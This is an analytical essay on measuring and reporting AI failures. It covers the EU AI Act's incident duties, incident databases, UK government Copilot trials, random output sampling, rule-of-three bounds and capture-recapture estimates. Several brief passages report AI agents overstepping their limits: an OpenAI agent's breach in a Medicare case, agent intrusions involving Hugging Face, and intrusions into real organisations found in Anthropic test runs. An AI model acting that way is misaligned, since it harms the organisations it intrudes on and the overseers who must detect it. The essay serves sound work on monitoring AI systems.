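The duties of deployers, which are in Chapter III, were postponed. As a result, for at least sixteen months a provider has to report serious incidents, but the hospital or employer most likely to see them has no duty under the Act to tell the provider.

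Article 73 may not require much of anybody today, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are also in the postponed part of Chapter III. The Omnibus also exempts systems on the market before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Read literally, the exemption covers nearly every high-risk system now on sale. A law-firm note, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), identifies transparency rules, such as labelling AI-generated content, as the main new work for companies from August.

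### A duty to report and a duty to look

A company can report only the incidents it knows about. Suppose two providers' systems each cause 50 serious incidents in a year. The first provider monitors its system closely and learns of 30, while the second waits for complaints and learns of 5. If both report every incident they know about, the first looks six times as dangerous, and regulators and journalists have 25 more reports to ask it about.

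The EU deadlines run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so they do not speed up detection. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit that started on discovery would have made OpenAI report its agent's breach sooner, but it would not have helped the company discover the breach any earlier.

The EU AI Act has two duties that require companies to look for failures in high-risk systems even if nobody has complained. One, in Article 72, requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission was going to prescribe a template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with a voluntary one, due with guidance by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more freedom to fit the plan to the product, but also lets them write a less thorough one.

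Article 26 covers deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must:

- monitor the system's operation, following the provider's instructions for use;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think the system presents a risk;
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities;
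- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.

The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

The first item is weak because the provider writes the instructions. If they require a hospital only to check that the service is running and read the error messages, the hospital can comply without checking whether any output is correct. The six months may also be too short to catch slow failures. Microsoft's default for Copilot's audit log is 180 days, slightly less than six months, so a customer that used Copilot for a high-risk purpose would have to change the setting.

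Many deployers believe that monitoring is "the vendor's job", according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by a practitioner who helps organisations prepare for the Act.

A separate article of the Act places both kinds of duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. They must "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents without undue delay, according to Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This summer's intrusions by AI agents raised questions about which incidents the requirement covers. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials responded to the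 intrusions by saying developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Illinois's audits are another way to get someone to look for incidents. If a developer had reported none, an auditor could ask how it had searched for them. Whether auditors will ask depends on how the state and the developers define the auditors' task.

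### One false summary under each rule

An assistant summarises a supplier's contract for the council and gives the notice period as 30 days instead of 90. A colleague spots the mistake before anyone relies on it.

| Rule or collection | Would it cover the error? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | Summarising supplier contracts isn't a high-risk use, and no harm occurred |
| California SB 53 | No | The error fits none of the four kinds of incident |
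| New York RAISE Act | No | Same definition as California |
| Illinois audits | Very unlikely | The auditor examines the developer, and the council has the only evidence |
| AI Incident Database | Possibly | It accepts "near harm", but somebody would have to submit the case |
| OECD monitor | Only if the press covered it | It finds cases in news reports |

The first three answers stay the same if nobody spots the mistake and the council pays for an unwanted year of software. Contract summaries still aren't a high-risk use. Even if they were, under the draft guidance, serious harm to property depends on damage that stops the owner from using it, and the council could still use the software. The OECD's broader definition would count the loss as an incident.

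Suppose the assistant summarises job applications, a high-risk use, and leaves out an applicant's main qualification. If a recruiter notices, there is no harm and nothing to report. If nobody notices and the council rejects the applicant, that single mistaken rejection probably falls below the Commission's threshold. The provider would have to report if the assistant did this systematically to women or to people from one ethnic group. But to find such a pattern, somebody would have to compare many summaries with the original applications, which no single rejected applicant could do.

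### How public databases collect cases

Public databases have much lower thresholds than the laws. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Members of the public submit reports, and a leaderboard ranks the most frequent submitters. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm. The AIAAIC Repository, an independent collection, also takes public submissions and includes events that could have caused harm, but it covers only events that have become public.

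These collections are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen. A council that is thinking of buying a recruitment tool can search for similar tools and find out what went wrong elsewhere. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because a case has to become public before an editor can add it. If *N* is the number of incidents in a year, *v* the share that become public and *e* the share of those that editors add, the database gains

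C = N × v × e

new entries. Suppose there are 10,000 incidents in the first year, 1% become public and editors add half of those, which makes 50 entries. The next year there are only 8,000 incidents, but newspapers have become more interested in AI and cover 3% of them. The database gains 120 entries. Its count has risen by 140% while incidents have fallen by 20%.

The share of failures that becomes public also differs greatly between kinds of failure. Deloitte's invented references reached the press because a government department had published them and an academic recognised a colleague's name. A wrong notice period that costs a council a year's subscription is less likely to become public, because it is dull, embarrassing and known to few people. A ranking of AI harms by number of entries will therefore over-represent failures that are visible, strange or connected with a famous company.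 The leaderboard probably adds some distortion, since one volunteer interested in self-driving cars can add many entries about them.

Incidents are hard to count even when the cases are known. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is one incident or many. If an update makes the same contract assistant fail in 300 councils, either 1 or 300 is a defensible count. Comparing categories is just as hard, because the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some based on the cause of a failure and others on the harm, and nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

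None of the collections records how many times people used the AI systems without trouble, so nobody can turn their counts into a rate.

### What developers publish, and a proposed report form

Sidhu and colleagues reviewed eleven safety frameworks from AI developers. Eight developers explicitly describe a "bug bounty", a payment to outsiders who find flaws, but only six explicitly describe a channel for reporting problems. Bounties mostly reward security researchers, so someone who gets a wrong contract summary from an AI tool is unlikely to earn one. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA describe ways to trace what happens to their AI downstream. NVIDIA's method is a watermark in the model's output, which could help an organisation recognise that a faulty document came from AI.

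The researchers also found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. Hospital staff can turn to ECRI, but councils and law firms have no obvious equivalent.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard form for reporting to an outside body in stages. The first report need only include what the reporter can reasonably know. The outside body then gives the case a number, and later reports add the investigation's findings. Reporters describe what the system did before explaining why, and record its intended use separately from its actual use. This separation would help with general chat tools, whose makers rarely intended the particular use that went wrong.

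The dates may be the most useful fields. The reporter enters when the incident began, when somebody detected it and when the system returned to normal, and marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The first two dates show how long detection took, which outsiders can't calculate for several of the laboratories' own cases.

The form has no field for how somebody found the failure, so a regulator couldn't learn from it whether alarms, users or auditors find the most failures. It also has no field for how often the organisation used the system. The reporter must choose a type of harm from a list without a "none" option, which is awkward for a near miss. These gaps would be easy to fix. The paper doesn't describe a trial of the form, so nobody knows how long it takes to fill in or how many people would finish it.

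### Should the law require more reports?

In its draft, the Commission defends a high threshold by arguing that minor reports would give authorities information that requires no action. The likely volume of reports supports this argument. In the earlier example of 1,000 office workers using Copilot, staff spot about 100 wrong answers a week even at the 1% error rate. If staff reported every such error in a country with five million such workers, the regulator would receive 500,000 reports a week. At ten minutes each, reading them would occupy about 2,100 full-time staff. Most reports would concern typing errors and wrong dates, and a report of a dangerous fault could easily wait months to be read.

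Some researchers still want broad reporting duties. Sidhu and colleagues cite Dixon and Frase, who favour mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, however minor. They also cite Paeth and colleagues, who point out that some harms look trivial individually but become severe in aggregate. The recruitment assistant is a good example, because each faulty summary looks like a slip. This is a strong reason to collect minor failures somewhere, but a much weaker reason to send each one to a government office.

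Companies also worry that a report will be used against them. According to act legal, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should reassure developers about the regulator, but a customer who sues might still want to see the report. Lawmakers could give companies the kind of limited protection from penalties that American pilots receive, with similar exceptions so that companies couldn't escape penalties simply by reporting.

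Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that no safety policy can prevent every serious failure, so governments need to learn what harm AI does in practice. They say existing regulators could then deal with much of that harm without new powers. The report also argues that the threshold for reporting should depend on the purpose of reporting. By that standard, California's own list of reportable incidents suits a state that wants warning of a catastrophe, but it is nearly useless for tracking whether office assistants are getting worse.

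A regulator with the second purpose could ask for totals. A council would still need to report serious incidents individually, but it could keep near misses in its own system and send a quarterly count, along with the number of AI requests from its usage dashboard. Compiling these figures might take an afternoon, and the regulator could use them to track the rate of near misses over time. A council that never checked its AI outputs would report no near misses, however many had occurred, so the regulator would also have to ask how many outputs someone had checked.

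## Checking samples of work and estimating missed failures

To find out how often its AI assistant is wrong, a council can wait for staff to report errors or check a random sample of answers against the contracts. Reports give only a minimum number of errors, but with a random sample the council knows how many answers it checked, so it can estimate the error rate. The reviewer also checks answers that nobody has complained about, and so can catch a wrong answer like "30 days" even though the officer believed it.

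Checking takes staff time, and a small sample will probably miss the particular error that is about to cost the council money. Reports are better than samples for finding a failure to fix today, but samples give a better estimate of how many failures there are.

### What hospitals miss when they wait for reports

The best measurements of how much harm goes unreported come from American hospitals, because federal inspectors looked for harm themselves and then asked the hospitals what staff had reported. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) started with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the records for warning signs, such as a diagnosis the patient did not have on admission. Physicians then read the 420 flagged cases and found 302 harm events, from temporary injuries that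 needed treatment to deaths.

Hospitals answered questions about 293 of those events. Every hospital that replied had an incident reporting system, but these systems had captured 40 of the events, or an estimated 14%. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death.

Staff had reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens at a definite moment and hospitals train people to report it, while a catheter infection is common and develops slowly. A wrong but plausible date from an AI assistant is more like the infection than the fall.

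More consistent reporting would have closed only part of the gap. Administrators judged that 25% of all the events went unreported even though staff usually report events of that kind. If staff had reported all of those, the systems would have captured 38% of events. Staff probably didn't regard most of the remaining events as reportable.

The 14% may be somewhat low, because hospitals answered two years later and may have lost reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits. But the physicians could find only harm that had left a trace in the records, so the true number of events may also have been higher.

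The figure of 49% missed comes from a repeat of this exercise, in which HHS OIG drew a new random sample of patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had captured 35%. The 49% is not directly comparable with the earlier 86%, because the earlier study counted only what was in incident reporting systems, while the later one also counted other kinds of surveillance. TechTarget nevertheless treats the fall as an improvement in reporting. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals had most often captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from hospitals looking for harm, with little change in how often staff reported it. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* suggests only that hospitals "may have improved".

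In both studies, hospitals' reporting was no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones.

### One thousand Copilot licences

The UK's Department for Business and Trade used several methods to study the same AI tool, which makes its trial useful for comparing them. It gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 1,000 staff from October to December 2024. About 70% were volunteers, and the department picked the rest at random from across its teams and grades. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) describes four sources of evidence:

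| Method | Who took part | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's dashboard | All licence holders | How many people used Copilot, and in which applications |
| One-week diary | 300 people, a response rate of 32% | Each task, the time it took, satisfaction, and a few questions about the whole trial |
| Interviews | 13 licence holders and 6 colleagues without Copilot | Experiences and attitudes |
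| Observed tasks | 6 people with Copilot and 5 without | Time taken, and marks for accuracy and quality |

According to the dashboard, an average of 64% of licence holders were active each week, and 30% on a typical working day. They averaged 72 Copilot actions each over the trial, slightly more than one per working day. The department could not get these figures for individuals, so it couldn't compare each person's use with their experience of errors.

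The diaries contained 1,424 tasks. Volunteers recorded 82% of them, more than their share of the licences. But they were no more satisfied than the randomly chosen staff, and the department decided not to adjust the results. The people who returned a diary may still differ in other ways from the two-thirds who didn't.

The diary also asked people how satisfied they were overall and whether Copilot had ever presented them with false or misleading information as fact.

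| Overall satisfaction | Share of 300 | False information presented as fact | Share of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied or very satisfied | 72% | Had not seen any | 43% |
| Neither | 8% | Had seen some | 22% |
| Dissatisfied or very dissatisfied | Under 1% | Unsure | 11% |
| Had not used Copilot | Under 1% | Had not used Copilot | 3% |
| Did not answer | 19% | Did not answer | 22% |

About 65 people had seen false information, yet only two were dissatisfied. This is reasonable, since someone can catch an occasional mistake and still find a tool worth having. But a manager who looked only at satisfaction would have seen almost no sign of the problem.

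### Why 22% of people is not an error rate

The department asked about satisfaction, time and usefulness for every task, but it asked each person only once whether they had seen false information during their whole time with Copilot. The answers therefore don't show whether someone saw one false statement or saw one every day.

The share of people who have ever seen an error also grows with use, even if the tool stays the same. Suppose that everyone had used Copilot 40 times by the week of the diary and recognised something false in 1 of every 160 uses. The share who had seen at least one false statement would be

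1 − (159/160)^40 ≈ 22%

After 80 uses, the figure would be 39%. In the interviews, people who used Copilot less tended to report fewer inaccuracies, which fits this pattern. The 22% also excludes false statements that nobody recognised. If users recognised only a tenth of all false statements, the true rate in this example would be 1 in 16.

The 43% who had seen nothing false are just as hard to interpret. Some of them may have used Copilot only to correct the tone of their emails, and others may have believed false statements it gave them.

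For each task in the diary, people recorded whether they had checked the output and what they had changed. If the diary had also asked whether the output contained anything false, it would have produced a rate of noticed errors per task. The published results on checking are also hard to use, because they group people who didn't check an output with people who thought the comparison with normal work made no sense. Staff spent less time than usual checking 51% of the emails they wrote with Copilot, which could mean that the drafts had fewer errors or that staff were less careful.

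### What happened when somebody marked the work

In the observed tasks, researchers watched people complete short exercises on made-up work material, such as analysing a spreadsheet and presenting the results on a slide, or comparing two reports and emailing a summary to senior staff. A researcher, not the user, marked the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without | Time with Copilot | Time without |
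|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet analysis | 1.5 | 2.7 | 25:01 | 20:33 |
| Slide | 1.5 | 5 | 10:47 | 18:30 |
| Summary of reports | 4 | 2.5 | 12:37 | 41:34 |
| Email | 4.3 | 4 | 7:30 | 7:43 |

Copilot did well on the written work. People who used it wrote more accurate summaries and finished them about 29 minutes faster. On the spreadsheet, people with Copilot were slower and less accurate. On the slide, they saved nearly eight minutes, but their work was much less accurate. A dashboard that converts activity into time saved would record the slide task as a success.

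The diaries had made Copilot look better at spreadsheet work. People were satisfied with it in at least 74% of the data-analysis tasks they recorded, and reported saving an average of 0.6 hours on each, even after the department subtracted time spent on outputs nobody used and on tasks people would not otherwise have done. They may not have noticed the errors. The two results could also both be right, because people chose which of their own tasks to give Copilot, whereas the researchers set everyone the same exercise.

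The groups were very small. Three people did the spreadsheet exercise with Copilot and three without, so one unusually weak Excel user could have changed the result. Three whole-number marks cannot average 1.5, so the marker either gave half marks or left somebody out. The department warns readers to treat the results with caution, and Copilot has changed a great deal since early 2025. The method is more useful than the scores, because it produced the trial's only direct evidence on whether the work was right and needed only eleven people, a mark scheme and a few days of two researchers' time.

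The department concluded from the diaries and interviews that Copilot's outputs were mostly accurate. That may be right, but users' impressions can't establish it, because users can't report errors they didn't notice.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The department's trial was part of a larger one, in which 20,000 staff at twelve British government organisations had Copilot licences from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days a year.

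The figure comes from a survey with 7,115 responses. People estimated how much time they saved each day, without anyone timing their work, by choosing a range from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts used the middle of each range, except for the highest, which they counted as 60 minutes. The Government Digital Service says that its figures are self-reported and that it could not establish how people spent the time they saved.

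The survey covered familiarity with AI, how often people used Copilot and in which applications, how effective they found it, how much time it saved and how they would feel about losing it, but none of the listed topics was about errors. Accuracy came up only when people could write or speak freely. Concern about incorrect information was one of the five main themes in the written feedback, and a human-resources participant in a focus group worried about mistakes in grievance cases. Some staff also found that Copilot agents had difficulty identifying which documents they had used for an answer, which makes checking harder.

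The trial therefore produced a precise-looking figure for time saved but none for mistakes. If someone saves 26 minutes a day but spends one day a month repairing the damage from a wrong answer, most of the saving disappears. The survey could not have detected this unless people subtracted the repair time themselves. With 20,000 users, checking even a few hundred outputs would have provided an estimate of mistakes to compare with the 26 minutes.

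### How many outputs to check

Suppose a council checks *n* randomly chosen outputs and every one is correct. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p*, the probability that a sample contains no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The *95% upper bound* is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect being studied. Statisticians approximate it with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of checks and works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 30 checks that find no failures, the council can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. After 300, it can be fairly confident of a rate below 1%.

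The same equation tells the council how many outputs to check if it wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

| True failure rate | Checks needed | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,300, Anthropic's estimate for one severe form of disempowerment | About 3,900 | 324 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many outputs the organisation produces, as long as it checks only a small part of them. A council with 20,000 answers a month and a ministry with 20 million both need 299 checks to detect a 1% failure rate, so sampling takes relatively little effort for large organisations.

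A sample that does contain failures gives an estimate with a range around it. If the council finds 6 failures in 300 checks, the estimated failure rate is 2%, with a 95% range from about 0.7% to 4.3%. That range is too wide to rank suppliers but narrow enough to rule out a failure rate of 10%.

Drug regulators have faced the same choice between samples and reports. If no patient in a study has a particular side effect, they use the rule of three to set an upper limit on how common it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If the side effect then appears only in voluntary reports after the drug goes on sale, their guidance advises against calculating its frequency from those reports. The rule can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, because a small study produces a high upper limit. This is acceptable as long as readers treat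 the figure as a limit rather than an estimate.

These estimates work only if the sample is random. Reviewers who choose which conversations to read will pick interesting ones, so software should select them instead. It can select only from conversations the organisation has logged, which leaves out those on personal accounts. The council may also want to check a larger share of contract answers than of birthday messages. It can do so if it calculates a separate failure rate for each kind of output and weights the rates by how common each kind is.

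The council also has to decide whether to sample the assistant's answers or the finished letters. If 2% of answers are wrong and colleagues correct three-quarters of the mistakes, the error rate in finished letters is 0.5%. The council should sample answers if it wants to know whether an update has made the tool worse, and letters if it wants to know what residents and suppliers receive.

Testing before launch has the same limits. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that developers often test a model on far fewer requests than users will later send it.

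If a failure occurs once in 10,000 requests, 300 tests have a 97% chance of missing it, while a million user requests will produce about 100 cases. The method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives each test request a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail. The scores grow predictably with the number of requests, so a developer can forecast failures at full scale from a much smaller test. This suits a developer that already knows which failure to look for, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, but it won't help a council discover that its assistant misreads notice periods.

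### Estimating the failures that nobody found

An organisation with two incomplete lists of failures can use the overlap between them to estimate how many failures are on neither. Ecologists developed this method, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark and release one catch, then see how many fish in the next catch are marked. The method also works for records. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* compares deaths in official records with deaths in church records to estimate how many were in neither.

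Suppose the council's users flag 40 real failures in a month. Reviewers search the same month's logs and find 60, of which 12 are also on the users' list. The reviewers have therefore found 12 of the 40 flagged failures, or 30%. If they found 30% of all failures, their 60 must come from a total of

40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two lists contain 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different failures, so 112 are missing from both. The formula in the Bohol study gives the same answer directly by multiplying the 28 failures that only users found by the 48 that only reviewers found, then dividing by the 12 that both found.

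The council needs a reference number on each output to tell whether two entries concern the same failure, and it has to discard flags raised by people who were merely annoyed. The estimate is also sensitive to chance. It would have been 267 with an overlap of 9 and 160 with an overlap of 15.

Two lists of the same kind of event can differ greatly in completeness. *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method*, a French study, estimates the number of kidney injuries caused by medicines. Researchers who assessed a group of patients had identified 75% of the estimated total, while the database of voluntary reports contained 6.1%.

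#### When the two lists are not independent

The calculation assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. With AI errors this is probably false, because an absurd answer is easy for everybody to notice and a plausible one is hard for everybody. Suppose the council really had 300 failures:

| | Obvious | Plausible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 200 | 300 |
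| Flagged by users | 30 (30%) | 10 (5%) | 40 |
| Found by reviewers | 36 (36%) | 24 (12%) | 60 |
| On both lists, on average | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The lists and their overlap are unchanged, so the estimate is still 200, and the council would believe it had missed 112 failures when it had missed 212. Another 500 errors that neither users nor reviewers could recognise would not change the estimate.

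The estimate can also be too high. If reviewers skip conversations that users have already flagged, to avoid doing the work twice, fewer failures appear on both lists. With 4 failures on both lists instead of 12, the estimate would rise to 600.

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites earlier work showing that nobody can test directly whether two lists are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three lists, because a third makes it possible to assess whether the other two are linked. The council could use supplier complaints as its third list, since suppliers have their own reasons for noticing errors.

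Random selection removes much of the problem, because when software chooses which conversations reviewers read, a user's flag doesn't affect whether they read a particular one. But the council can then estimate the failure rate from the sample alone, and needs the users' list mainly to find out what share of failures users report. Capture-recapture is most useful when an organisation already has two lists and no random sample. Since AI errors differ so much in how easy they are to notice, the council should usually treat the capture-recapture estimate as a minimum.

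### Reviewers make mistakes too

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" in a medical study to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. A reviewer who reads the assistant's answer without opening the contract will accept "30 days" as easily as the officer did.

Like classifiers, reviewers have a sensitivity *s* and a false-positive rate *f*, so the failure rate they record is

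recorded rate = ps + f(1 − p)

If 1% of outputs are failures, and reviewers recognise 70% of them but wrongly fail 1% of good outputs, they will record a failure rate of about 1.7%, and more than half of the recorded failures will be false alarms. The remedy takes little work, because a second person needs to recheck only the few outputs that the first reviewer failed.

Missed failures are harder to correct, because nobody knows which of the passed outputs to check again. If reviewers find no failures in 300 checks but recognise only 70% of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.4%, not 1%. The council can estimate the share of failures its reviewers recognise by adding outputs with known errors to the sample and counting how many they catch. The estimate is rough, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

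Two reviewers can also check the same outputs separately. If one finds 8 failures, the other finds 9 and 6 of these are the same, capture-recapture gives an estimate of 12 failures in total, so the first reviewer would have caught about two-thirds. Factory inspectors miss defects too. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) develops estimates for cases where nobody recorded which defects both inspectors found, and compares them with capture-recapture, which needs that record. Keeping the record from the start is much simpler for the council.

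An AI model can review far more outputs than people can, but people need to check samples of both the outputs it passes and those it fails. Suppose a model reviews 10,000 answers, fails 1,000 and passes 9,000. Staff check 300 from each group and find that 150 of the failed answers and 3 of the passed answers are wrong.

- Real failures among the 1,000 it failed: about 500
- Real failures among the 9,000 it passed: about 90
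- Estimated failure rate: 590 ÷ 10,000 = 5.9%

Relying on the model alone would have given an estimate of 10%. The estimate of 90 missed failures is the least certain figure, since 3 failures in 300 checks are consistent with anything from about 20 to 260 among all the passed answers. Without checking passed answers, organisations can't estimate how many failures the model misses, though many would be tempted to skip this half of the checking because nearly every answer turns out to be fine.

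Before checking samples, an organisation has to write down what counts as a failure. HHS OIG found that hospitals defined harm narrowly, and recommended that health agencies agree on common definitions. A council could count a wrong notice period as a failure and an American spelling as a minor flaw. If it changes the definition in June, it can't compare July's results with May's.

### A failure rate beside active users

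Hospitals have for years published rates of harm based on small, regular samples of patient records. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) describes a Swedish hospital that reviewed 20 randomly chosen records every month from 2009 to 2012 and expressed the harm it found per 1,000 patient-days.

For an AI tool, the equivalent is failures per 1,000 checked outputs. This is how it could look beside the usual adoption figures, with invented numbers:

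| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 600 | 900 |
| Outputs | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Outputs checked at random | 300 | 300 |
| Failures found | 6 | 15 |
| Failures per 1,000 checked | 20 | 50 |
| 95% range | 7 to 43 | 28 to 81 |
| Estimated failures in the month | 800 | 4,000 |

There appear to be five times as many failures as before, because use has grown and the tool has got worse. An executive who saw only the first two rows would miss this and think the project was going well. The ranges overlap, so chance could explain some of the difference, and it would be sensible to check a few hundred more outputs before calling the supplier.

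The dashboard also has to show the number of checked outputs, because "no failures found" may mean that nobody checked anything. Small monthly samples take time to give a useful estimate. After one month of 20 checks with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as 14%, but after twelve such months the upper bound falls to about 1.2%. A small organisation should therefore show a rolling twelve-month figure and ignore month-to-month variation.

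A failure rate can become a target as easily as a user count. A project manager whose bonus depends on a low failure rate has reason to define failures narrowly or to choose lenient reviewers. Sample selection should therefore be automatic, and the reviewers should come from outside the project.

Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) acknowledge in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* that reviewing patients' records has practical and financial drawbacks, even though many regard it as the best way to estimate how often harm occurs. For office AI, checking a sample can take relatively little time. Checking 300 outputs at five minutes each takes 25 hours, which is about what three users save in a month by the British government's estimate of 26 minutes a day each. A council with 900 active users probably doubts those savings if it can't spare three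 users' share to check whether the answers are right.

A reviewer can realistically check a notice period in five minutes, but a legal summary might take an hour, and a list of ideas for a staff party has no correct answer. The council could limit the sample to outputs that someone can check against a source, as long as it states that the rate covers only those outputs.

### Agents' long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of actions to finish one task, so the failure rate depends heavily on what the organisation counts. If 1 action in 1,000 goes wrong and a task takes 200 actions, the share of tasks with at least one failure is

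1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18%

A supplier could truthfully advertise a failure rate of 0.1% for an agent that makes a mistake in nearly one in five tasks. Some of those mistakes won't matter, because agents often notice and correct their own errors. A useful measure would count tasks that ended with an uncorrected failure.

Checking whole tasks is slow. If a reviewer needs an hour for each, 299 tasks take about eight working weeks, and a small council may not run that many tasks in a month. Reviewing randomly chosen actions is faster but misses failures that show up only across several steps. An agent might open the right contract, copy the notice period correctly and write a polite letter, but end the wrong agreement. The council could instead check the result of every sampled task and read the steps only for tasks that ended in something hard to undo, such as a payment or a letter to a supplier.

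Random sampling is also the wrong way to look for the rarest and worst failures. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions into real organisations. If a set of that size contained three bad runs, a laboratory would have to sample about 89,000 runs, or 63% of the set, to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. It would do better to search every run for signs of a specific danger, such as unexpected internet access, and use random checks to find errors that nobody thought to search for.
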